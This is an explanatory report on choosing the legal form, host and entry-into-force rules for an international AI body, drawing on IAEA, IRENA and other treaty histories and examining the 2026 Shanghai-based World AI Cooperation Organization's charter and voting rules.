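# Choosing the legal form and host for a new international AI body

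## The choice of legal form, host and powers

An international AI body is an organization, panel or standing arrangement through which states deal jointly with artificial intelligence. The idea dates back at least to 2018, when Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The G7 group of large industrial democracies rejected the plan in 2019 after a US veto, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp recount in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Talks moved to the OECD, a Paris-based organization of mostly wealthy democracies, and the plan became the Global Partnership on AI. Many later proposals called for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Maas and Villalobos reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions in *International AI Institutions* (2023).

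Most writing on a new international AI body is about what the body would do. Much less covers its legal form or host. Maas and Villalobos left the question of hosts to later research and did not expect to find much commentary on it. A founder has to settle both the legal form and the host early, because they determine who can sign the body's contracts and whether it can oblige a state to do anything.

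### Two separate choices

The legal form is what a body is in law. The host is the existing organization or government that houses the body's secretariat, or permanent staff.

In 1953, states signed a treaty creating CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, with a council to decide its budget and program. CERN hires its own staff and signs its own contracts. The AI Policy Observatory, by contrast, is part of the OECD, which opened it in February 2020 to analyze AI policy and bring governments, companies and researchers together. The Observatory has no treaty of its own, and the OECD signs any agreements it needs.

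A treaty can also be run from within an existing organization. The Biological Weapons Convention is a full treaty, but its parties never founded an organization to run it. A small support unit inside the UN's disarmament office does that work.

*Legal personality* is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, which lets a body sign contracts, own property and go to court. A body without it has to rely on its host's. For example, when a developer opens a model to outside testers, either the AI body or its host has to sign the agreement and be responsible if the details leak.

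A *founding treaty* is the agreement between states that creates an organization and sets its powers, organs and membership. A signed treaty becomes binding only on its *entry into force*, usually after a set number of states have ratified it, meaning that they have formally consented to be bound. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, Cihon and colleagues note. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which sets rules but does not found an organization, also needs ratification to enter into force. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and needs five ratifications, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) counted eighteen countries and the European Union as signatories and still treated ratification as a future event.

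*Privileges and immunities* protect a body from lawsuits, searches, taxes and similar state actions so that it can work independently. The host state, where the body has its seat, usually sets them out in a *host country agreement*, which also covers premises and visas.

The main options look like this:

| Option | How founders create it | Whose legal personality | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organization | States ratify a founding treaty | Its own | CERN |
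| UN subsidiary organ | A UN organ adopts a resolution | The UN's | UN Environment Programme |
| Specialized agency | A founding treaty, plus an agreement with the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter | Its own | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Related organization | A founding treaty, plus a UN cooperation agreement outside those articles | Its own | IAEA |
| Hosted club | States agree on terms, often without a treaty, and an existing organization lends a secretariat | Usually the host's | Financial Action Task Force, at the OECD |
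| Private-law foundation | Founders register it under one state's national law | Its own, under that law | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance |
| Network of national institutes | Public institutes agree to cooperate | None; each institute keeps its own status | The network of AI safety institutes |

Specialized agencies and related organizations are first created by treaty and then linked to the UN. A founder who wants "a UN agency for AI" therefore has to get a treaty ratified. A subsidiary organ needs only a resolution, but it remains legally part of the UN.

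### What the job requires

The choice among these options depends on the powers the body needs, which depend on its job. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible tasks into four institutional models. Maas and Villalobos have seven, including emergency response and the distribution of AI's benefits. Scientific assessment, standard setting, testing models and verifying compliance show the range of jobs. For each, a founder has to ask whether the body must bind states, employ its own staff and sign contracts, enter premises, or see confidential model information. Such information includes whatever a developer does not publish, such as a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), training details, internal test results and unreleased versions.

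**Scientific assessment** needs the least authority and staff. Ho and colleagues describe a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would develop a shared account of the opportunities and risks of the most capable systems. The precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which aims to inform policy without prescribing it, so states take on no duties to act on its findings. Outside scientists write its reports, and for one recent assessment 234 of them, from 66 countries, drew on some 14,000 papers. This work needs only a modest secretariat, which a host can supply, and no power to inspect sites.

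An AI panel can work without companies' confidential information, but on some questions it will know less than the companies do. Climate scientists had a large public literature to summarize, while Ho and colleagues found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. Maas and Villalobos also cite other researchers' concern that limited access to data hampers the study of digital technologies.

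**Standard setting** needs permanent staff, since committees have to meet and texts need constant revision, but it needs less legal force than one might expect. Ho and colleagues note that the Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering without a founding treaty, and that many states that are not full members adopt them because they see it as in their interest. The International Telecommunication Union issues recommendations that gain authority when national regulators write them into their own rules.

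Civil aviation comes closer to a binding duty. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that departs from an aviation standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization. Jianyun Huang, an international lawyer, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that this modest rule produced a culture of compliance because states could see one another's deviations. States also have a stronger incentive to comply, because other states keep flights from jurisdictions without the organization's certification out of their airspace. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict AI imports in the same way. None of this requires entry to premises, and it usually doesn't require confidential information, although a committee writing rules for model testing would do better if some of its members had seen how developers test.

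**Testing models**, by contrast, requires staff, contracts and the ability to keep secrets, but not the power to bind states. Neither scheme includes a type of institution specifically for testing. The nearest is the AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues, a research center similar to CERN, with large computing resources and its own engineers. It would get access to models through agreements with the leading developers, so either the project or its host must be able to sign them.

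Entry to premises matters little for a testing body, because much of the work can happen remotely. Researchers can develop evaluations and red-teaming protocols (procedures for provoking a model into misbehaving) through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Research into a model's internal mechanisms requires the weights and the architecture, though perhaps not those of the newest model. Either kind of access carries a risk for the developer, because a tester might copy the weights, imitate the model from its outputs or work out how to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues would reduce this risk by restricting membership, dividing information among teams and controlling how researchers reach the model. These precautions may persuade a developer to cooperate, but a testing body that relies on contracts alone cannot compel a developer that refuses.

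**Verifying compliance** can require all four powers, depending on how intrusive the monitoring is. In the least intrusive form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In a more intrusive form, an organization checks whether governments have adopted and enforced the right rules. In the most intrusive form, inspectors visit large data centers, roughly as IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. States must then accept a duty to admit the inspectors, and the organization must employ and protect them. The inspectors will also see things that companies and governments want to keep secret. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Some states will fear that rivals are cheating in secret, and some will fear that inspections will expose their own secrets.

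Most international law addresses governments and not private actors, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* points out, so each member of a treaty would normally have to require its own data centers to grant access. A proposal by Trager and others, which Maas and Villalobos summarize, builds on that fact. National regulators would oversee the developers, the international body would certify whole jurisdictions, and members would put up trade barriers against uncertified ones. Fewer outsiders would then see industrial secrets, but everyone would have to trust the national regulators.

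Researchers disagree about whether inspection of AI can work at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Many of them express doubt that anyone can monitor fast-changing software as inspectors monitor uranium. Baker, whose work is among those reviewed, thinks the problem is manageable if inspectors concentrate on hardware such as chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Chips are a better target than software, but unlike uranium they emit no radiation. Trained weights also have no equivalent among nuclear materials, because anyone can copy them once they have leaked or been released.

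Of the four jobs, only intrusive verification requires a treaty. A General Assembly resolution, a foundation's statutes or a memorandum among institutes cannot oblige a state to open a data center to inspectors. Even with a treaty, the powers may come slowly. The IAEA began in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took on its leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997.

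### Whether to create anything new

Before choosing a form, a founder has to ask whether the world needs another body. By late 2026 the field is fairly crowded. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both set up by the General Assembly in August 2025. In July 2026, twenty-nine states signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Xinhua reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's own AI work and the network of national institutes are also active. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay, describes an emerging structure built by actors with different kinds of power and no common plans.

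The case for one central body is largely that it would be more powerful and efficient. Cihon and colleagues cite the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules have so much influence that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures that might conflict with them. Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and its parties corrected this only decades later, in the Kigali Amendment. Having many bodies also means many meetings, which small states and civil society groups struggle to attend, and every secretariat has to compete for the same scarce machine learning experts.

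A central body also has drawbacks, according to Cihon and colleagues. Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, nineteen countries needed eight months to agree on a tariff cut of 26 percent, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach 38 percent among 125 parties. A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists have a single target, an outdated mandate is hard to change, and a public failure could discredit better proposals for years. The more a body demands of its members, the fewer countries will join. The Paris Agreement's negotiators removed most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and colleagues don't take a side. They think a well-designed central body could help, but a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation.

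Huang takes a firmer position, arguing that only a treaty organization can make and enforce binding standards. To make negotiations easier, he would start with a framework convention and add protocols as agreement grows. His case is strong for a regulator but much weaker for a scientific panel, which has nothing to enforce.

Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, doubts that states want such a regulator. He had argued for an international AI agency in 2021, but four years later he saw no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency. In it, they promised the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and asked for a proposal for a coordinating office that would draw on existing resources. Chesterman also objects that organizations like the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation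 by private companies, which build most of the leading models. The Shanghai signing shows that some states are still willing to back a new treaty organization. It is weaker evidence that they want an inspectorate, since the stated aim there is to promote cooperation and governance.

Others would build on existing institutions. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed a new International Artificial Intelligence Organization in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (2020). By 2020 the OECD, UNESCO and others had started work on AI, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith concluded that another institution would be counterproductive as long as one of these could take on the role. They liked the OECD's observatory because it was informal and flexible but could use the OECD's established machinery if members later wanted something firmer. A new body hosted by an existing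 organization gets its host's staff and legal status from the first day, but also its political limits. The OECD is limited by its membership, and to lead on AI worldwide it would have to find a way to represent states outside it.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith also asked how formal the body should be. A formal intergovernmental organization has a binding founding instrument, a defined membership and substantial permanent machinery. An informal one, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, runs on shared expectations and has little machinery of its own. They set out six trade-offs and applied each to AI:

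| More formal | Less formal | Their judgment for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | Flexible cooperation | Violations are hard to detect, which favors binding rules, but the problems are too new to fix the rules yet |
| Delegated authority, at a high cost in sovereignty | State autonomy | National security makes states reluctant at first; strong oversight will probably be necessary later |
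| Collective control of information | Close control of information | States guard what they know about powerful technologies until a treaty requires more |
| Low costs over the long run | Low cost of a first agreement | Speed matters more at the start |
| A complex central administration | Minimal administration | Less is enough until members agree on purpose and agenda |
| Suits routine problems | Suits crises and uncertainty | AI is highly uncertain |

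On all six, they advised starting informally, with non-binding guidelines and standards and a neutral host country, and left open a later move to something more formal. Part of their argument relied on international discussions of AI having just begun, which is no longer true. Their points about national security and uncertainty have held up better. Their advice also suits a body that publishes assessments or standards better than one that needs to send inspectors into data centers, which an informal body cannot do.

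An informal body can still have a well-developed structure. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI bodies and instruments, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Global Partnership on AI, which has no founding treaty, got four points out of five, and the network of safety institutes got three. The Shanghai organization, which they scored on its plans before the signing, got one. Informal arrangements can also become more formal over time, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did when it grew into the WTO after almost half a century.

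## Founding an organization by treaty

A body that has to bind states needs a founding treaty, and setting one up takes seven steps. Governments agree to negotiate, draft a text, adopt it, sign it and ratify it at home. The treaty then enters into force, and the new governing body holds its first meeting. Many AI proposals are modeled on the IAEA, which President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Its founding treaty, called the Statute, entered into force a little over three and a half years later, on 29 July 1957.

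### From mandate to first meeting

Negotiators first need a mandate, an agreement on what the talks will cover and who will take part. The UN General Assembly can give one in a resolution, or a group of states can start talking without one from the Assembly. Either way, governments can lose a lot of time arguing over the subject. In March 1954 the United States gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of the proposed International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Soviet Union insisted on a total ban on nuclear weapons first, as Fischer recounts in his history of the agency. The United States answered on 1 May that it would create the agency with or without the Soviet Union. By September the Soviet government was willing to discuss peaceful uses separately from disarmament, and on 4 December the General Assembly unanimously endorsed the plan. Talks on an AI body could stall in the same way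 if some governments wanted to discuss model testing and others export controls on chips.

Drafting goes faster in a small group. Eight states wrote the first version of the Statute: the United States, Britain, France and Canada, plus the uranium producers Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. The United States gave the group a draft on 29 March 1955, and on 22 August it sent the agreed text to 84 states for comment, of which 39 replied. The Soviet Union had by then decided to take part, and in February 1956 it joined the group along with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India. The twelve states finished their draft in eight weeks.

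Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, recommended this method for later treaties in *Atoms for Peace*. They preferred a small but representative group, including the states with most at stake, to a committee of the whole General Assembly. A conference of all members would then receive the draft and change it only if two thirds demanded it. The method annoys the states it excludes. Burma's delegate complained in 1954 that nobody had asked Asia or Latin America to help organize the agency. Including more states also has a drawback, since India used its place in the group to resist extensive inspections.

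The next step is adoption, which fixes the wording. A special conference or the General Assembly can adopt a treaty. The IAEA's founders held a conference in New York, which opened on 20 September 1956 with 82 states. The twelve nations that prepared the draft had also written the conference's rules, which required a two-thirds majority for amendments and gave delegates only eight working days to propose them. Delegates adopted about half of the amendments that came to a vote, but Fischer judges the final text essentially the same as the twelve-nation draft. The conference approved it on 23 October, after about five weeks. Without a prepared draft and strict rules, a conference of that size could have argued for much longer.

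Signing a treaty is quick. Seventy states signed the IAEA Statute on 26 October 1956, the first day, according to Hansard (1957), the record of the British Parliament. Any delay tends to come from disputes about who may sign. The Statute was open for ninety days to members of the UN or its specialized agencies, which excluded the People's Republic of China. The Soviet Union objected, and the dispute over who represented China continued in the IAEA for fifteen years.

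Each government must then ratify the treaty through its own constitutional process, and most of the unpredictable delay occurs at this stage. Syria and Madagascar signed the founding treaty of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) the day it opened for signature in January 2009, but didn't ratify it until 2026. Chile signed the same day and still hasn't ratified it.

Ratification can also require changes to other laws. In 1957 the United States could join the IAEA with the approval of Congress or the consent of the Senate. But before it could supply the agency with nuclear material under the existing Atomic Energy Act, Bechhoefer and Stein explained, officials would have to negotiate a further agreement, the president would have to certify in writing that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to defense, and the text would have to sit before a congressional committee for thirty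 days. Similarly, a government's laws on trade secrets or export controls might prevent it from sharing what an AI testing body's treaty requires.

When its treaty enters into force, an organization exists in law but still has no budget, staff or seat. The IAEA's founders prepared for this by adding an annex to the Statute, which took effect the day the Statute opened for signature. The annex created a Preparatory Commission of eighteen states that could hire staff and borrow money from the UN. The Commission drafted the first budget and program, a headquarters agreement and the rules of procedure. The first General Conference could therefore open in Vienna on 1 October 1957, two months after the Statute entered into force.

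The founders had overlooked that the Conference could approve only a budget proposed by the Board of Governors, and that the Board could not exist until the Conference had elected some of its members. The delegates therefore held a short regular session to elect those members, let the Board meet, and then reconvened in special session. Many had expected a scientist from a neutral country to run the agency, but the United States put forward Sterling Cole, an American congressman. The Soviet delegates recorded their objection but did not force a vote, apparently because a Czechoslovak ambassador had become the Board's first chairman in return.

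### How many ratifications, and whose

An entry-into-force clause sets how many states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and may also require ratification by particular states. A low number lets the organization start sooner, while a more demanding clause makes it more likely that the important states are members from the start.

The IAEA's founders used both kinds of condition. Article XXI of the Statute, as published by the IAEA, requires eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. A footnote in the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) gives the date of each ratification. Guatemala ratified first, on 29 March 1957, and the eighteenth ratification came on 16 July. The Soviet Union was then the only one of the five listed states to have ratified, so the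 Statute did not enter into force until 29 July, when the other four ratified. It had twenty-six parties that day.

So the list delayed the agency's start by thirteen days. Without it, the IAEA would have started with the Soviet Union as a member and the United States still outside, although the United States had promised the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235. The list also protected the states that ratified early. The Soviet Union could ratify in April knowing that the Statute would bind it only if at least two of the four Western powers followed.

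Because the IAEA's clause required ratification by "three of the following five" states, three of them had to stay out to block the treaty. In general, if a clause requires *k* of *n* named states, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them to block the treaty. Had the IAEA's clause required all five, any one of them could have blocked it. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty is still not in force because it requires all 44 states on its list to ratify. The weakness of the IAEA's looser wording was that Britain, Canada and France could have satisfied the clause without either superpower.

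A clause can also describe a class of states without naming them. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) needed twenty-two ratifications to enter into force, including seventeen from states with at least one installation whose reactor had achieved criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction). This requirement ensured that the convention would cover many of the countries with reactors, without giving any single country a veto.

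Requiring a high number of ratifications, without naming the states that must ratify, gives a treaty broad membership, but it can take years and doesn't guarantee that any particular state will join. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, needed 65 ratifications. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it. A large state that doesn't want to miss the first decisions may feel pressure to join as the start date approaches, but a founder can't count on it.

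### Three later foundings

A treaty that requires only a set number of ratifications can enter into force before some major powers join, as IRENA's did. Its founding treaty needed twenty-five ratifications from any states, and entered into force thirty days after the twenty-fifth. Seventy-five states signed in Bonn on 26 January 2009. The dates in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)* (2026) show that the first twenty-five to ratify included Germany, India and South Korea, but also Liechtenstein, Palau, Tonga and the Maldives. The United States ratified in March 2011, China joined at the start of 2014, and Russia joined in 2015. Brazil applied in 2018 and has not completed its accession.

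The agency could begin work without these states, and most of them joined later. Their absence was much easier to tolerate than it would have been in an arms inspectorate, because the agency advises governments on renewable energy and a member benefits from that advice whether or not China has joined.

The IAEA took nine months to go from signature to entry into force, while IRENA took more than seventeen. Hélène Pelosse, IRENA's interim head, was therefore wrong to call its ratification "the fastest ever witnessed for such a process" in an announcement by IRENA (2010).

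The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a lender based in Beijing, was faster than either. Its founding treaty opened for signature on 29 June 2015 and entered into force on 25 December. This required ratification by at least ten states that together held at least half of the bank's initial capital. The capital condition took longer to meet, and by the day the treaty took effect, seventeen states with 50.1 percent of the capital had ratified it. A capital requirement is sensible for a bank, which can't lend without capital, and it doesn't make ratification by any particular state a formal condition. But China had subscribed about 30 percent, so in practice the other states would have struggled to bring the treaty into force without it.

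The International Organization for Mediation, which helps states and companies settle disputes, needed only three ratifications. Thirty-three states signed its convention in Hong Kong on 30 May 2025, and it entered into force on 29 August. Three members are enough to create a legal person and open an office, but their joining is very weak evidence of how many governments will bring their disputes to the organization.

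| Organization | Opened for signature | Condition for entry into force | Entered into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 26 October 1956 | 18 ratifications, including 3 of 5 named states | 29 July 1957 | 9 months |
| IRENA | 26 January 2009 | Any 25 ratifications | 8 July 2010 | 17 months |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | 29 June 2015 | 10 ratifications, with half the initial capital | 25 December 2015 | 6 months |
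| International Organization for Mediation | 30 May 2025 | Any 3 ratifications | 29 August 2025 | 3 months |

The IAEA and the bank both started sooner after signature than IRENA, even though their treaties required ratification by states of sufficient weight. In both cases, powerful governments wanted the organization and had prepared to ratify. The table therefore may not predict how long a new organization would take. It covers only four organizations that succeeded and omits treaties that never entered into force. It also leaves out the time before signature, which was almost three years for the IAEA.

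### Two clauses for an AI testing body

Suppose that a group of governments wants to found a body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The simplest clause might read:

> This Agreement shall enter into force on the thirtieth day after ten States have deposited instruments of ratification.

IRENA's record gives some idea of what a founding treaty would produce. Its first ten ratifications took just over a year and came from the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Liechtenstein, the Maldives, Sweden, Germany, Norway, Palau, Serbia and Tonga. An AI body with similar members could hire staff, rent computing power, test any model whose weights are public, and sign contracts with developers who wanted an independent test.

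But nearly all of the leading developers are in the United States and China, largely beyond the reach of these members' laws, and these developers might offer the body only model versions they had already released. The body would then legally exist but spend its budget on models that matter less. The United States or China might also later agree to join only if the members rewrote the rules.

A second clause would try to prevent this:

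> This Agreement shall enter into force on the thirtieth day after ten States have deposited instruments of ratification, provided that these include the United States of America and the People's Republic of China.

If this clause is ever satisfied, the body starts with the two members whose laws can reach most of the developers it needs, and it has a better chance of adequate funding. Neither country has to accept outside testing while its main rival stays free of it. But either one can block the treaty without openly refusing it, by signing it, praising it and leaving it with its legislature for ten years. Each can also demand concessions in return for ratifying. If either never ratifies, the other eight or more states will have spent their effort on a treaty that binds nobody. Agreements between rivals do fail in this way. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues,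 2024) notes that START II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, never entered into force because the two disagreed.

Naming countries could also make the treaty outdated. If a leading developer appeared in France or the Gulf, the clause would not cover that state. The drafters could instead describe a class of states, as the nuclear safety convention does. The class might be states in which a developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that some regulators have used. This would be harder to check than whether a state has a working reactor, because a developer may not disclose how much computing power it used. Someone would also have to decide which states qualified before the treaty had given anyone the authority to do so. And as training methods improve, a fixed threshold would become a less accurate description of the frontier.

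For a testing body that works by contract, a compromise looks better than either extreme. The treaty would take effect once ten states had joined, including at least one of the United States and China. The organization could then start with direct access to some important developers, and neither government could block it alone. However, a body that began with only one of the two might look like that country's project, and the other might never join. The compromise would not suit an inspectorate, because a state is unlikely to open its data centers while its main competitor keeps its own closed. An inspectorate's treaty should probably require both countries to join before it takes effect, despite the wait.

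### Whether the IAEA is a good founding model

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. Belfield answers several objections to the comparison with the IAEA. The objection most relevant to the agency's founding is that key states must first agree on the scale and nature of the problem. Critics say these states agreed about nuclear energy in 1957 but don't agree about AI.

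Belfield replies that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security. He concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus, especially about future models, but argues that tests of each new generation, the AI summits and international scientific reports would supply evidence. This is a reasonable answer to a government that doubts the danger, but a less convincing one to a government that accepts the danger and still prefers to deal with it alone.

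The history of the IAEA gives him a stronger reply than the one he makes, because the critics exaggerate how much the powers agreed. In 1946 the United States proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and punish violators, with no veto for any country. The Soviet Union wanted existing weapons destroyed first. A UN commission argued about the proposal for more than two hundred sessions and gave up in 1949. The Soviet Union was also skeptical of Eisenhower's 1953 plan. According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, it eventually joined the talks because it expected political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy worldwide.

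The main change since 1946 was that states were asked for less. Fischer points out that a state joining the IAEA took on only one legal obligation, to pay its share of the costs. It had to accept inspections only if it received the agency's help or asked for them. In return, governments expected cheap electricity and access to scarce uranium. The founders didn't need to agree on how dangerous nuclear technology was, as long as most of them wanted what the agency seemed to offer.

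Thailand, probably prompted by the United States, proposed that the agency could inspect any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Some delegates thought this naive because no sensible government would ask to be inspected. The treaty included the clause anyway, and it later became a legal basis for the inspections that most countries accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Founders who can't get strong inspection powers at the start can still draft a treaty that allows for them later.

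Belfield's plan for AI is similarly gradual. National institutes would test models and learn to share results, summits would turn their methods into common standards, and monitoring would begin with published company policies before anyone tried to inspect a data center. He points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors. He answers critics who say the IAEA has already failed as a model by noting that most assessments credit it with building consensus on safeguards and detecting violations. That reply concerns the mature agency, so it is weaker support for copying the 1957 version in a field where developers release new models every few months.

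A founder also needs something to offer members in place of uranium. Wasil and colleagues found that shared benefits helped attract members to both the nuclear and the chemical weapons agencies. Belfield proposes offering access to advanced chips, which only states that complied with the agency's standards could import. This might persuade countries that need to buy chips, but the country that controls the supply has much less reason to join, since it already has chips and can set its own terms for selling them.

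The IAEA had this problem. Many members of the US Congress preferred to supply other countries directly, so that they could choose the recipients and apply American safeguards. By the end of 1959 the United States had made nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and the agency never became the nuclear fuel bank that Eisenhower had imagined. An AI agency that relied on chips to attract members would need its main supplier to promise, preferably in the founding treaty, not to make side deals on easier terms.

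## The World AI Cooperation Organization, founded by treaty in 2026

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its seat in Shanghai, is the first intergovernmental organization for AI with its own founding treaty. It attracts members much as the IAEA did in 1957, by offering them technology and asking for little in return.

### From proposal to ratification

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The government planned from the start to put the headquarters there, at least provisionally, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organization would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation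 Organization' Launched by China* reported. On 17 June 2026 the government told reporters that it was speeding up preparations, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

A month later, on 16 July, representatives of 29 states signed the founding treaty, called the Agreement, in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Most signatories were Asian or African. The others were Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia.

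Eight more states signed in July: Dominica on the 30th, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on the 31st, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

China went from proposal to signed treaty in less than a year, while the IAEA's founders took almost three years. The IAEA's negotiators had to reconcile two rival superpowers. WAICO was largely one government's project, and its treaty left many details for later.

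The term "founding members" is premature, because signing does not make a state a member. Under Article 15, the Agreement enters into force after three ratifications, the same low number that the International Organization for Mediation required. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported, making China the first state to do so and leaving two more ratifications needed. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman still spoke of getting the organization up and running, Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO had also not settled its leadership when the eight later states signed.

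### Broad purposes and few powers

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the Agreement's main clauses. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make human-centered AI available to all, to widen international cooperation, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to deal jointly with AI's risks. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI and lists what it may do:

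- match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it;
- help members build up their skills and capacity;
- align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- support joint research and open-source development;
- promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organizations.

The guidelines that Ma expected to come first are now one of several items on the list. None of these items lets WAICO inspect a data center, test a model without its developer's consent or require a company to hand over information. Members could still agree on common safety tests, and a developer could volunteer its models, but a company that refused would face no consequences from WAICO itself.

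Magliveras thinks WAICO might nevertheless adopt legally binding principles and guidelines for AI without a further treaty. The functions he lists are a weak basis for this, because they allow the organization to coordinate rules and build consensus, and an international organization normally has only the powers its members have given it. States that joined for training and technology would have good grounds to object if the Council, WAICO's governing body, began to impose duties on their companies.

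The restriction to civilian AI probably made the treaty easier to sign, since no government had to discuss its weapons. The restriction will be awkward to apply to general-purpose models, because hospitals and armies can use the same model.

WAICO has only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups. It elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, taking fair geographical distribution into account. The Agreement does not spell out the chairperson's powers, but Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so.

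Membership is open to every state and has no criteria, but the Council must approve applications. The Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. Companies develop most advanced models, but the clauses that Magliveras and SESEC describe mention companies only as possible donors. A working group might give them a larger role.

A member that wants to leave must give written notice and name a departure date at least a year away. Leaving does not cancel what it already owes.

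Magliveras describes no clause on immunities. WAICO will need a host country agreement with China to cover its status, immunities and facilities. The New Development Bank (2022), another treaty organization in Shanghai, has concluded such an agreement.

Before the signing, Guey and colleagues scored the plans for WAICO one out of five for institutional structure. The Agreement now provides for everything on their checklist, so WAICO has most of the structure of a formal organization, but it has very little authority over AI developers. This complicates Huang's argument that only a treaty organization can make and enforce binding standards. Even if he is right, a treaty organization has those powers only if its members write them into the treaty.

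### How many votes carry a decision

Article 7 sets a quorum of two thirds of all members. The Council must first try to decide by consensus. If it has exhausted every effort to do so, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

With *N* members, the quorum is 2*N*/3, rounded up. If *y* members vote for a proposal and *n* vote against it, it passes when

*y* / (*y* + *n*) ≥ 2/3,

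which simplifies to *y* ≥ 2*n*. A proposal therefore needs at least two votes in favor for every vote against. This gives the following minimums, assuming one vote per member:

| Members | Must be present | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

With 29 members, two thirds is 19.3, so 20 must attend. Two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 must vote in favor. Magliveras writes that any 13 members could carry a decision. He may have rounded 13.3 down, or he may have started from a quorum of 19, which is slightly too small but for which 13 votes would be enough.

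The UN General Assembly counts only members that vote yes or no as "present and voting", and WAICO's Council would probably read the phrase the same way. Abstentions would then lower the number of votes needed for a two-thirds majority. If 20 members attend and one abstains, 13 votes are enough. If eleven abstain, six are enough, and if 19 abstain, a single vote in favor carries the decision. The Council could prevent this by counting abstentions as votes in its rules of procedure. With 20 members present, a proposal would then always need 14 votes in favor.

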